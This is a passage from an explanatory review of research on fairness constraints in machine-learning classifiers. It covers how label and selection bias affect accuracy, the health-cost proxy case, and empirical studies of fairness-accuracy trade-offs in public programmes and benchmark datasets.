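The fair classifiers sometimes scored worse than the ordinary one against the biased labels, as in earlier studies, but they scored better against the true labels, and their lead grew as label bias increased. On the COMPAS test set with unequal base rates, they were at first less accurate even against the true labels, but overtook the ordinary classifier once label bias became severe enough. A constraint can therefore improve accuracy on the true labels even when the groups' base rates truly differ, provided the label bias is large enough to outweigh that difference.

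To test selection bias, Wick and colleagues held label bias at 20% and reduced the chance that a positive training example came from the protected group. The ordinary classifier learned to reject members of that group. Reweighing and the penalty on the training data overcorrected, selecting the protected group more often than the other. Unfairness in either direction reduced accuracy. The semi-supervised classifier kept selection rates nearly equal however strong the selection bias was, and it was more accurate than the ordinary classifier on both the true and the biased labels.

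The approach by Wick and colleagues depended on the assumption that selection bias affected only the training data, so the classifier could learn the correct balance between groups from an unbiased set of unlabelled people. One reviewer for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, called this a critical limitation because it is not obvious where a designer would find such people. The reviewers also complained that the experiments relied on synthetic data and that the simulated datasets were small, and they wanted comparisons with more than one existing method.

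One reviewer of the paper by Wick and colleagues suspected that it was attacking a straw man. In this reviewer's experience, researchers either assumed that their labels were correct or knew that their accuracy figures came from biased ones. The reviewer also pointed out that others had simulated label bias before. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer conceded that there might be more confusion in the field than he or she had thought, and raised the paper's score. The conference accepted the paper for its ideas, despite finding the technical contribution and the experiments weak.

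### Recovering the best classifier from biased data

Blum and Stangl asked when a fairness constraint recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier. In their model, Group B, the disadvantaged group, makes up a share r of the population. The two groups' best classifiers select equal shares of their members and are wrong about each person with the same probability η. These errors come from noise in the outcomes that no classifier could predict. The groups therefore have equal base rates.

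The training data are accurate for Group A but biased against Group B in one or both of two ways. With under-representation bias, each positive member of Group B stays in the data only with probability β. With labelling bias, each such member is recorded as negative with probability ν. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, so a learner's only problem is the bias.

With under-representation alone, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is the best classifier for the true population if

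(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

In the paper's example, η and β are both 1/3, and the best classifier selects half of each group, the "promising" people. If Group B has 180 members, 90 of them are promising. Two thirds of the group's positives are missing from the data.

| Group B | True positives and negatives | Positives and negatives in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Promising | 60 and 30 | 20 and 30 |
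| Unpromising | 30 and 60 | 10 and 60 |

Among the promising people left in the data, negatives outnumber positives, so a learner without a fairness constraint rejects all of Group B. Half of the group has positive real outcomes, so rejecting everyone is right 50% of the time.

Equal opportunity prevents the learner from rejecting all of Group B. The bias removes promising and unpromising positives from the data at the same rate, so the best classifier, which selects the promising members of both groups, still selects two thirds of the remaining positives in Group B (20 of 30). It also selects two thirds of the positives in Group A, so it satisfies the constraint even on the biased data. A classifier that rejects all of Group B can satisfy the constraint only by rejecting every positive in Group A too. If Group A also has 180 members, rejecting its promising members is wrong for 60 people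 and right for 30. In Group B, it is wrong for 20 and right for 30. Rejecting both sets is therefore wrong for 80 people and right for 60, so the learner does better by selecting them. That is the right decision for 120 of the 180 people in Group B, or two thirds, when the unpromising members are rejected.

With these numbers, the inequality becomes (1 − r)/3 − r/9 > 0, so r must be below 3/4. Rejecting everyone would fit the data equally well only once Group B was three times as large as Group A.

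The proof also has to rule out every other classifier that satisfies the constraint.

1. Suppose a classifier rejects some promising members of a group and accepts some unpromising ones. Reversing some of both decisions, in proportions that keep the true positive rate fixed, reduces errors on the biased data. The best candidate therefore makes at most one of these two kinds of change to the ideal rule.
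2. Equal opportunity then forces the change to be the same size in both groups.
3. Errors on the biased data rise or fall in a straight line with the size of the change, so the minimum lies at one end of the range. The only candidates left are the ideal rule, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone.

The full theorem allows both kinds of bias, and also allows negatives to be missing from Group B. If positives and negatives stay in the data with probabilities β₊ and β₋, two conditions must hold:

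(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋) > 0,

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊) > 0.

The first condition rules out rejecting everyone, and the second rules out accepting everyone. Both hold if Group B is at most a quarter of the population, η is below 1/3, and some correctly labelled positives remain, no matter how many people are missing or mislabelled.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, found a simpler way to see why this works. If q is the true probability that a member of Group B is positive, the probability according to the biased data is

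(1 − ν)q / (q + (1 − q)β₋/β₊).

This expression rises with q, so the bias changes everyone's apparent probability but keeps their order within the group. In the illustration, a true probability of 50% appears as 25%, so the right thresholds on the biased data are 50% for Group A and 25% for Group B. A learner constrained by equal opportunity will find thresholds that make the same decisions, even if nobody knows how many people are missing. These separate thresholds hold everyone to the same true standard, whereas those in the 2017 theorem held people with the same risk to different standards. Here, using a single threshold would discriminate against Group B.

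### Why other constraints recover less

People missing from the data distort selection rates. Only 120 of Group B's 180 members remain in the illustration, and 50 of them (42%) are promising, compared with half of Group A. The best classifier thus violates statistical parity on the biased data, and a learner that has to satisfy parity must choose a different classifier. When the groups are equally large, it fits the data best by rejecting 15 of Group A's 90 promising members.

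| Rule | Accuracy on the biased data | Accuracy on the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70.0% | 58.3% |
| Statistical parity | 65.0% | 65.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Blum and Stangl call statistical parity inadequate because it does not recover the best classifier. In this example it comes close and is much better than no constraint, but on the biased data it looks like the worst of the three rules.

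Blum and Stangl also wrote, mistakenly, that statistical parity has similar limitations when labels are wrong but nobody is missing. Changing people's labels does not change their applications, so any classifier selects the same share of each group as before. In the employer example, statistical parity recovers the best rule exactly. With pure labelling bias, statistical parity recovers the best rule under the same condition on r, η and ν as equal opportunity.

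Equalized odds recovers the best classifier when positives are missing from the data, under the same condition as equal opportunity, but not when positives are mislabelled as negatives. If a classifier correctly selects a mislabelled member of Group B, the selection counts as a false positive. This raises the classifier's apparent false positive rate in Group B only, so even a perfect classifier violates the constraint.

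A designer could instead reweight the data until positives are as common in Group B as in Group A. This works for either bias alone, but when both are present, their effects on the share of positives can cancel out. Suppose Group B has 200 positives and 600 negatives, and an ideal classifier could tell them apart perfectly. The data omit two thirds of the negatives and mislabel half of the positives, which leaves 400 people, 100 of them recorded as positive. The share of positives is still a quarter, as in Group A, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people who should be selected are labeled negative, so selecting them all produces as many errors on the recorded labels as rejecting the whole group.

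### Ideal data on which there is no trade-off

Dutta and colleagues started from how well the available information separates positive from negative cases within a group. They measured this by Chernoff information,

C(P₀, P₁) = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u, with the minimum taken over u between 0 and 1.

P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the features x among negatives and positives. C is larger when the two distributions overlap less, and the best classifier then makes fewer errors. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means d apart, C is d²/8.

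In the paper's example, a school admits people by exam score, and half of each group is qualified. In the privileged group, qualified people score 4 on average and unqualified people score 0. In the unprivileged group the averages are 4 and 1, so C is 9/8, compared with 2 for the privileged group. The most accurate cutoffs lie halfway between the averages, at 2 and 2.5. (The paper misprints the second as 1.5.) If the school keeps the privileged group's cutoff at 2, equal opportunity requires the same cutoff for the unprivileged group.

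| | Privileged, cutoff 2 | Unprivileged, cutoff 2.5 | Unprivileged, cutoff 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people rejected | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Unqualified people accepted | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Dutta and colleagues proved that this happens whenever one group has less Chernoff information than the other. The most accurate rules then violate equal opportunity, and equalizing them reduces accuracy in at least one group. (They define both fairness and accuracy through exponential bounds on the error rates, which approximate the rates themselves.)

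They also proved that there are always "ideal" distributions for the unprivileged group on which the fair rule is the most accurate and the group is as easy to classify as the privileged group. In the example, if unqualified members of the unprivileged group scored 0 on average instead of 1, a cutoff of 2 would be right 97.7% of the time for both groups.

The theorem proves that a rule can be suboptimal on one dataset and optimal on another, but not that the ideal data describe the real world or one that discrimination has hidden. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal distributions are not unique, and propose choosing those closest to the existing data. Requiring only that some rule be both accurate and fair on the ideal data could justify very different cutoffs. Suppose the ideal data gave qualified members of the unprivileged group a score of 5 and unqualified members a score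 of 1. A cutoff of 3 would be accurate and fair on those data, but with today's scores it would reject 16% of the group's qualified applicants. Dutta and colleagues exclude such cases by also requiring the rule to be fair on the existing data.

They also acknowledge an implicit assumption that, in the ideal world, every group is as easy to classify as the easiest group is now. In the exam example, the ideal distributions for the unprivileged group are copies of the privileged group's.

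Unlike Wick and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues assume that the recorded labels are correct and the bias is in the features, such as an exam that measures one group's ability less well. A school that uses a cutoff of 2 today therefore actually misjudges 9.1% of unprivileged applicants instead of 6.7%. Those extra errors would disappear only if the school had a better exam or more information about the applicants. The theorem may be a good reason to want such an exam, but it does not make the fair rule more accurate with the current one.

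Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, point out that equal Chernoff information does not guarantee fairness by the usual measures. They use a stricter definition, under which data are ideal only if the best classifier is exactly fair however false positives are weighted against false negatives. For two groups and a single bell-shaped score, equal opportunity then requires the groups to have equal base rates, the same ratio between the spreads of the positives' and negatives' scores, and the same distance between the average scores of positives and negatives relative to the spread. Real groups will rarely meet all these conditions, so the paper gives methods for finding the nearest data that do.

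### An assumption that biased data cannot confirm

In the employer example, the records list 50% of Group A and 25% of Group B as qualified. Imposing statistical parity on this data raises accuracy by 15 points if the records are wrong in the way described and lowers it by 5 points if they are right, and the employer cannot tell from the records which is the case.

Wick and colleagues acknowledged that enforcing fairness "could indeed hurt accuracy" if the groups really differ, and left practitioners to judge whether equality is a reasonable assumption. They also considered the objection that their argument is circular because they assume that the truth is fair and then conclude that fair classifiers are closer to it. They answered that a classifier that decides at random is also fair, so the assumption makes an improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

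Blum and Stangl defended the assumption of equal base rates by pointing to offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. This outside evidence concerns only those offences, so it doesn't support assuming equal base rates in hiring or lending.

Favier and colleagues worked out how much one can learn from the biased data, assuming that errors depend only on a person's group and true label. In one of their toy datasets, 56% of men and 44% of women have the positive label. Label bias could have produced these data from equal base rates, but the shared true rate could be anything from one third to two thirds. Each rate implies different corrections, so a designer who is sure that the base rates are equal still does not know whom to select.

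The data can sometimes rule out equal true rates for men and women. In another toy dataset, every man with a doctorate has the positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has the negative one. Random label errors would have broken this pattern, so the men's labels must be right, and 71% of men are truly positive. Among women, 27% have the positive label, including two thirds of those with doctorates. Label bias can therefore have hidden at most a third of the positive women, so the true rate for women is at most 41%. The test is hard to use in practice because it requires exact probabilities for every kind of person and fails if errors also depend on something else, such as a candidate's university.

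(Favier and colleagues use "we're all equal" for a different assumption, that group makes no difference once the other attributes are known. Under their definition, base rates can differ.)

### Matching the constraint to the bias

Favier and colleagues also explained why two of the fair classifiers in the 2019 simulations overcorrected. Label bias leaves people's features unchanged, so the gap between selection rates is the same on biased and unbiased data, and closing it moves a model towards the truth. Selection bias changes who is in the data, so a model that would be fair in the full population generally shows a gap on the biased sample, and closing this gap moves a learner away from the fair model. In their own simulations, a method that trains against an adversary was the most accurate under label bias but treated one group unfairly under selection bias. Reweighing, which should correct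 selection bias according to their theory, did worse than they expected. They suspected the type of classifier they had combined it with, but were not sure.

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) examines which fairness criteria still hold in reality when a firm enforces them on biased data. It does not assume equal base rates.

| Error in the data | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive equality |
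|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group recorded as unqualified | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group recorded as qualified | Satisfied | Generally violated | Satisfied |
| Features of the disadvantaged group measured too low | Violated | Violated unless only unqualified people are affected | Violated unless only qualified people are affected |

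A fairness criterion remains reliable if errors in the data do not affect the quantity it depends on. For example, recording qualified people as unqualified distorts the false positive rate, which is calculated from everyone recorded as unqualified. It does not change the scores of those still recorded as qualified, so the true positive rate is unaffected.

A firm can satisfy a fairness criterion and still make the wrong decisions. When qualified people in the disadvantaged group are mislabelled, a firm that enforces statistical parity or equal opportunity sets its thresholds too high for both groups and earns less than a firm with correct data. Liao and Naghizadeh tested this with American credit scores, treating the published repayment rates as the truth and lowering the apparent rates for black borrowers. Even a fairly small bias led an unconstrained lender to reject every black applicant.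 All the constraints they tested prevented this. With a large bias, a lender that enforced predictive equality even earned more than the unconstrained one, although its decisions no longer satisfied predictive equality when measured on the true data.

The researchers also deliberately mislabelled people in census income data and German credit data. Some of the constrained classifiers were then more accurate on the original labels than the unconstrained ones. These experiments don't assume equal base rates, but the researchers still chose the errors.

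Sharma and Deshpande extended Blum and Stangl's theorem to cases where some people's outcomes are noisier than others'. They proved a similar result for arbitrary data if the classifier may decline to decide a small share of cases. Their result for designers who can choose only from a limited set of classifiers requires the most accurate one in the set to be fair on the true data and robust, meaning roughly that it stays the best choice when the data change somewhat. The fairness requirement is hard to avoid, because a learner that obeys the constraint cannot choose a classifier that violates it.

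More recent simulations have had mixed results. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that mislabelling positive members of the disadvantaged group makes models much more unfair than leaving members of the group out of the data. In the tests in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), no method fully removed historical bias, and each improved some fairness measures while worsening others. Enforcing statistical parity reduced accuracy slightly or considerably, depending on which underlying variable the bias had affected.

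Researchers have also begun to aim explicitly for accuracy on unbiased data, even when they have only biased data to learn from, as in *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025). According to *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), there is still a need for remedies that work when the true labels are unknown. The true labels are usually unknown, because label bias mostly occurs where they are expensive or impossible to obtain.

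### Health costs as a proxy for health

Sometimes a better label is available. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because black patients had less access to care. Favier and colleagues cite this as a case of label bias.

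The health system automatically considered patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. At that cutoff, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained their own models on the same patients, using different labels, and examined the top 3% of scores from each.

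| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that selects more black patients is the less accurate of the two when judged by cost but the more accurate when judged by illness. The reversal that Wick and colleagues had simulated therefore appeared in real records, though it came from changing the label and not from a fairness constraint. Because the records contained a more direct measure of illness, nobody had to assume that black and white patients were equally healthy. If doctors diagnose fewer of the conditions that black patients have, this measure is also biased, and the model trained on it still selects too few black patients.

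## Tests on public programmes and benchmark datasets since 2019

In theory, a fairness constraint can lower accuracy a great deal or hardly at all, so only data can show the size of the loss in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, greatly reduced the disparities in models for four public programmes, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point. Studies of benchmark datasets, the public datasets on which researchers test new methods, have found losses from zero to 16 points. These results vary partly because the datasets differ and partly because of how the researchers measured the loss.

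### Four programmes with too few places

Rodolfa and his coauthors had worked with three government agencies that could not help everyone who needed it. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health care to people likely to return to jail. San Jose, California, had about 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties to inspect and too few inspectors to visit them all every year. El Salvador's education ministry had a limited budget for keeping students in school. They added a fourth case from public data so that others could reproduce it. This was a hypothetical programme to advise teachers whose projects might miss their fundraising goal on DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers raise money for classroom supplies.

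| Programme | Outcome predicted | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | White and non-white people |
| San Jose | Housing violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
| DonorsChoose | Project not funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty |

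They measured accuracy by precision at top k, the share of the k highest-ranked people who have the outcome, where k is the number of places. When k is fixed, precision also determines the true positive rate and ordinary accuracy. If precision in a list of 500 people falls by one percentage point, the list contains five fewer people with the outcome and five more without it.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured fairness by comparing the groups' recall, or true positive rate. Equal recall is also called equal opportunity. They chose this measure because the main harm in a programme like this is failing to reach someone who needs help. A ratio of 1.5 in Johnson County means that a white person who is heading back to jail is 50% more likely to be offered help than a non-white person who is.

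They equalized recall with group-specific thresholds, in four steps.

1. Train a large number of models on one cohort, such as one school year.
2. Use a model to rank the people in a later cohort within each group. For each person, calculate what share of the group's positive cases a list would include if it stopped at that person.
3. Merge the groups in order of that share and take the first k people. Recall is now equal, and the merged list shows how many places each group gets.
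4. Retrain the model on this cohort, give each group the same number of places in a still later cohort, and measure precision and recall there.

The last step reproduces the situation of a real agency, which has to choose people before it knows what will happen to them. The researchers repeated the procedure on five cohorts in El Salvador, nine in San Jose and ten in each of the other two settings.

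Without the adjustment, disparities in recall ranged from 50% in Johnson County, in favour of white people, to 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment reduced them substantially in every setting. The differences in precision were all below one percentage point, and none was statistically significant (p = 0.84 for Johnson County, 0.47 for San Jose, 0.71 for El Salvador and 0.83 for DonorsChoose). The models also remained useful, with precision more than four times the base rate in Johnson County and about twice the base rate elsewhere.

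More elaborate methods did no better. A composite that used whichever model was best for each group was less reliable for Hispanic people in Johnson County, who made up only 11% of each cohort, probably because a model can look best on a small group by luck. When the researchers resampled the data to make the Hispanic share larger, the composite caught up at around 20%. They also tried a method that builds equal false negative rates into training, but selecting the 500 people it scored highest was no fairer than selecting the top 500 from an ordinary model. The method equalizes error rates at its own threshold, which differs from the cutoff for the top 500.

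### Why the losses were small

Equalizing recall with a fixed number of places means taking some places from one group and giving them to the other. So

loss of precision = (share of places that change hands) × (average risk of those who lose a place − average risk of those who gain one).

The first factor, the share of places that change hands, was probably not small. Suppose two groups contain the same number of people with the outcome, and the model is equally precise for both. If recall is 1.5 times as high in one group, that group has 60% of the places, and equalising recall moves a tenth of all places to the other group. The loss then stays below one point only if the people who lose a place are, on average, less than 10 points riskier than those who gain one. If recall is three times as high, a quarter of all places must move, and the average gap in risk must be less than 4 points.

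The people involved must therefore have had similar risks. This is plausible because everyone who gains or loses a place is near the cut-off, where the rankings are noisy. A model that is right about half of the people on its list cannot reliably distinguish the 480th person from the 520th. Theory since 2017 explains in general why changes near the cut-off reduce accuracy very little.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggested that having few places also limits the loss of accuracy. The cut-off then falls among high scores, where many people have the outcome, so a small shift in a group's threshold changes its recall a lot. They expected larger losses where a model predicts much better for one group than for another, and in programmes with more places, where the cut-off falls among lower scores. In Johnson County, however, the adjusted and unadjusted lists were about equally precise at every length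 they tried.

The choice of criterion probably mattered too. If 30% of one group and 10% of another need help, equal recall lets the first group keep about three times as many places per person. Statistical parity would require giving places to the same share of each group. That would mean reallocating many more places, to people further from the cut-off. The study did not test statistical parity, so its results are not evidence that it would reduce accuracy only slightly.

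### What the tests could detect

A p-value of 0.84 means that the data are compatible with no loss, but it does not rule one out. Rodolfa and colleagues did not report how large a loss their tests could have detected, and with five to ten cohorts per setting, they may have missed a loss of several points. If precision varied by 3 points from cohort to cohort, a standard t-test between ten adjusted and ten unadjusted lists would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 4 points. With five cohorts, as in El Salvador, the loss would have to be about 6 points for the same chance of detection.

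Comparing the two lists within each cohort is more sensitive, because most people are on both. If the lists differ in 50 of their 500 places, chance alone typically changes the number of correct choices by about five, or one percentage point of precision. Averaging over ten independent cohorts would reduce that uncertainty to about 0.3 points, but the real uncertainty is larger because the cohorts are not independent. The San Jose data, for example, cover the same 4,593 properties throughout.

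The small measured differences are therefore better evidence than the p-values. In an early test on one Johnson County cohort, the researchers adjusted every model they had trained, and precision fell by an average of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The study is evidence against losses of several points in these four programmes, but it cannot distinguish a loss of half a point from none. Half a point corresponds to two or three people in Johnson County and 50 students in El Salvador.

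### The contrast with Broward County

The 2017 study of pretrial detention reported a trade-off that can be large in practice, while Rodolfa and colleagues called theirs negligible. Yet both teams used almost the same method. They took an ordinary model, fixed the number of people to select and set a separate threshold for each demographic group.

| | Broward County | Four programmes |
|---|---|---|
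| Decision | Jail before trial | Help or inspection |
| Share selected | 30% | About 3% in El Salvador, 11% in San Jose |
| Constraint | Statistical parity and two others | Equal opportunity |
| Measure of loss | Violent crime by released defendants | Precision among those selected |
| Test data | A random 30% of the same defendants | A later cohort |

Their findings are also more similar than they sound. The 9% increase in violent crime under statistical parity corresponds to a fall of just under 2 percentage points in the share of detainees who would have reoffended. This fall is larger than the losses in the four programmes, as one would expect from a stricter criterion, but only slightly.

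The 9% looks large because it is a percentage of the relatively few violent reoffenders whom the Broward court would release. El Salvador's programme, by contrast, can reach only a small share of dropouts. San Salvador, the state in the study, has about 300,000 students a year, so at the base rate some 75,000 drop out. The 10,000 students selected would include about 5,000 of them. If precision fell by as much as in Broward County, the programme would miss about 180 more, increasing the number of dropouts without help by about 0.25%.

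The programmes were also a more realistic test of whether group thresholds go out of date. A random split cannot test this because it puts people from the same period in the training and test data. Rodolfa and colleagues found that their thresholds still worked on the next cohort.

### Comparisons of fairness methods from 2019 to 2023

Another line of research compares many fairness methods on the same few datasets. Friedler and colleagues published an early comparison in 2019 and found, according to Narla's *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), that the results depended on how they split the data into training and test sets. *FairPrep* (2019) traced much of the instability in such studies to untuned model settings, and found that how researchers clean the data also affects how well a method works. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for methods that build fairness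 into training, reports that inconsistent data preparation and splits made earlier comparisons unfair.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran one of the largest comparisons of this kind in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They tested 17 methods (12 distinct ones, some in several versions) on eight tasks from five datasets, with seven kinds of model and 50 random splits for each combination. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations, while fairness improved significantly in only 46% on average across four measures.

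They also compared each method with a crude baseline that replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the more common answer in the data. This narrows the gap between groups by making the model less informative. Any worthwhile method should keep more accuracy than the baseline for the same reduction in the gap. Reweighing, Kamiran and Calders's method, either beat the baseline in this way or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of its runs. Across all the methods, however, a quarter of the runs worsened both.

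That last figure is hard to explain as a tradeoff between accuracy and fairness, since those models lost accuracy without becoming fairer. Chen and colleagues suspected that methods designed for one fairness measure often do badly on others. One method designed for statistical parity worsened both accuracy and the statistical parity gap in 1.3% of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and fairness in 22.6% when the researchers measured fairness by error rates instead.

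Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether the more complicated methods outperform post-processing, which sets a threshold for each group after training. Post-processing had been the standard baseline since 2016, and hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five of which came from American census surveys and covered 0.6 to 2.3 million people each. They used four standard types of model, alone and combined with five fairness methods, and tried 50 settings for each combination. Their criterion was equalized odds, usually across four racial groups.

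On every dataset, Cruz and Hardt applied group-specific thresholds to the scores of the single most accurate model. At every level of fairness, the result matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. This agrees with a 2016 theorem by Hardt and colleagues that post-processing is close to optimal if the original scores are close to the best possible ones. Cruz and Hardt think that modern methods come near that standard on tabular data, but they did not test images or text.

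They found that the complicated methods lost at least as much accuracy as simple thresholds did to reach the same level of fairness. Their most accurate income model had error rates that differed by up to 38 percentage points between racial groups, and reducing that difference still lowered accuracy.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, found some exceptions under statistical parity. On the COMPAS data and a set of face photographs, two methods that build fairness into training reached better combinations of accuracy and fairness than group thresholds. The difference on COMPAS was about as large as the variation between runs, and the same two methods also produced more bad combinations at other settings. Sakata and Fukuchi compared complete methods rather than thresholds applied to the same scores, so the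 two methods may have done better because they learned better scores.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of these comparisons reused a handful of datasets, including COMPAS and the 1994 census income data. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled FairGround, a much broader collection of 44 datasets, each with between 118 and 3.2 million records. Nearly 60% of the datasets still come from the United States. They combined each dataset with different sensitive attributes to create 136 test cases. They then applied seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression to each case, with five random splits, for a total of 5,440 models.

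Many of the methods changed fairness or performance by 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the changes were larger, fairness usually improved and performance usually fell. No method was consistently the best. Simson and colleagues then trained models to predict how well each method would work on a given dataset. The most informative property overall was how accurately a person's group can be predicted from their other attributes, which also determines the loss in Menon and Williamson's theory. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others.

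FairGround attributes the small changes in accuracy to methods that did not work. A method that leaves a model as unfair as before will naturally leave it as accurate too, so these results are not evidence that a model can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy.

The COMPAS results in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026), averaged over five random splits, depend substantially on the method used.

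| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap (points) | Statistical parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68.1% | 24.2 | 17.1 |
| Constraint using recorded race | 67.4% | 15.4 | 12.2 |
| Creating extra training examples to balance the groups | 60.1% | 20.3 | 15.1 |
| Removing attributes related to race | 59.5% | 20.5 | 18.5 |

The constraint lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and removed about a third of each gap. The last two methods lowered accuracy by 8 points or more and narrowed the gaps less. Those larger losses came from the choice of method, so testing only those two would overstate how much accuracy must be given up for a small gain in fairness on these data.

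Narla tested one method, the post-processing tool in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, three kinds of financial and health data, education and a benchmark collection. Two of the eight use the same law school records, leaving seven independent sources. Narla could calculate the loss of accuracy under statistical parity in five evaluations, where it ranged from about zero, for one of the COMPAS models, to 15.9 points, for a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. That model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. A random forest, which averages many larger trees, narrowed the gap between groups by almost as much on the same records and lost 1.0 point of accuracy.

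The constraint reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 models where the gap had been above 20 points. It usually widened the gap in the four models that were already nearly fair.

| Loans and model | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural businesses, logistic regression | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Agricultural businesses, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Consumers, logistic regression | 1.8 | 1.9 |
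| Consumers, gradient boosting | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Narla concludes that a company should check how unfair a model is before imposing a constraint. This is sensible, but there is little evidence that constraints harm nearly fair models. One of the three increases is a tenth of a point, and the other two come from the same set of loans. The constraint may not have caused them, because Narla's procedure changed something else at the same time.

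### Choosing the measure of accuracy

Narla's original models flagged everyone with a risk of at least 50%, the threshold that maximizes ordinary accuracy. The constrained models used thresholds that maximized balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among people with the outcome and the accuracy among people without it. This change can greatly reduce ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint.

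Balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold for flagging people is the base rate, b, rather than 50%. Flagging a person with risk r has an expected gain in balanced accuracy of r/(2b), because the person may have the outcome, and an expected loss of (1 − r)/(2(1 − b)), because they may not. The gain exceeds the loss when r is above b.

In an invented group of 100 borrowers, 60 have a 10% risk of default, 36 have a 30% risk and 4 have an 80% risk, so 20 default on average.

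| Threshold | Flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 82.4% | 57.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 68.0% | 68.8% |

Accuracy falls by more than 14 points even without a fairness constraint. The same seems to have happened in Narla's consumer loans, where 20% of borrowers default. The share that the gradient boosting model predicted would default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group. Narla acknowledges this and notes that separating the effect of the fairness constraint from the effect of maximizing balanced accuracy would require an unconstrained model that also maximizes balanced accuracy, which the study did not include. An unknown part of the 15.9 points is therefore not due to the fairness constraint.

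The change of objective could also explain why the agricultural models became less fair. With the original threshold, the gradient boosting model predicted default for about 2% of businesses of every type, so the gap between types could not be wide. With the new thresholds, it flagged between 16% and 19%, depending on the type of business, and the gap in percentage points more than tripled. Yet the ratio between partnerships and corporations, the two types that Narla compared, moved from 0.65 to 1.04, much closer to equality. Whether the constraint succeeded for this model therefore depends on whether fairness is measured by ratios or differences.

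Results in other studies also depend on how accuracy is measured. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, one version of a post-processing method ranked second of 17 at preserving balanced accuracy and eleventh at preserving ordinary accuracy. Both rankings are valid, but a researcher who reports only one can make the method's effect on accuracy look small or large.

### Tolerance and the baseline model

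The accuracy of two fairness methods is comparable only if both leave the same gap in error rates between groups. Researchers often compare post-processing that makes error rates exactly equal with a method that leaves a gap of several points. Accuracy falls fastest as the last part of the gap closes, so the second method will look more accurate even if it is no better.

Exact equalized odds is especially demanding because the model often has to make some decisions at random to bring the groups it predicts better down to the level of the others. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a difference of 5 points between groups made the random decisions unnecessary. They wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any tolerance, which earlier packages could not do.

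For the same reason, the loss of 0.7 points in Lin and Booth's table reflects reducing the gap on the COMPAS data from 24 points to 15, not achieving full equalized odds. Closing the rest of the gap would probably cause a larger loss for each point closed.

A poor baseline can make fairness appear to reduce accuracy more or less than it does. Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate, and group thresholds that equalize its error rates reduce this to 76%. A new fairness method reaches 78% with equal error rates. The 2-point improvement may come from a better type of model or more computing time, rather than a better way of equalizing error rates. Cruz and Hardt check this by "unprocessing" the fair model, choosing new thresholds for its scores that maximize accuracy and ignore fairness. If that raises its accuracy to 82%, equalizing error rates lowers accuracy by 4 points in both cases, and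 the new method is more accurate because its underlying model predicts better.

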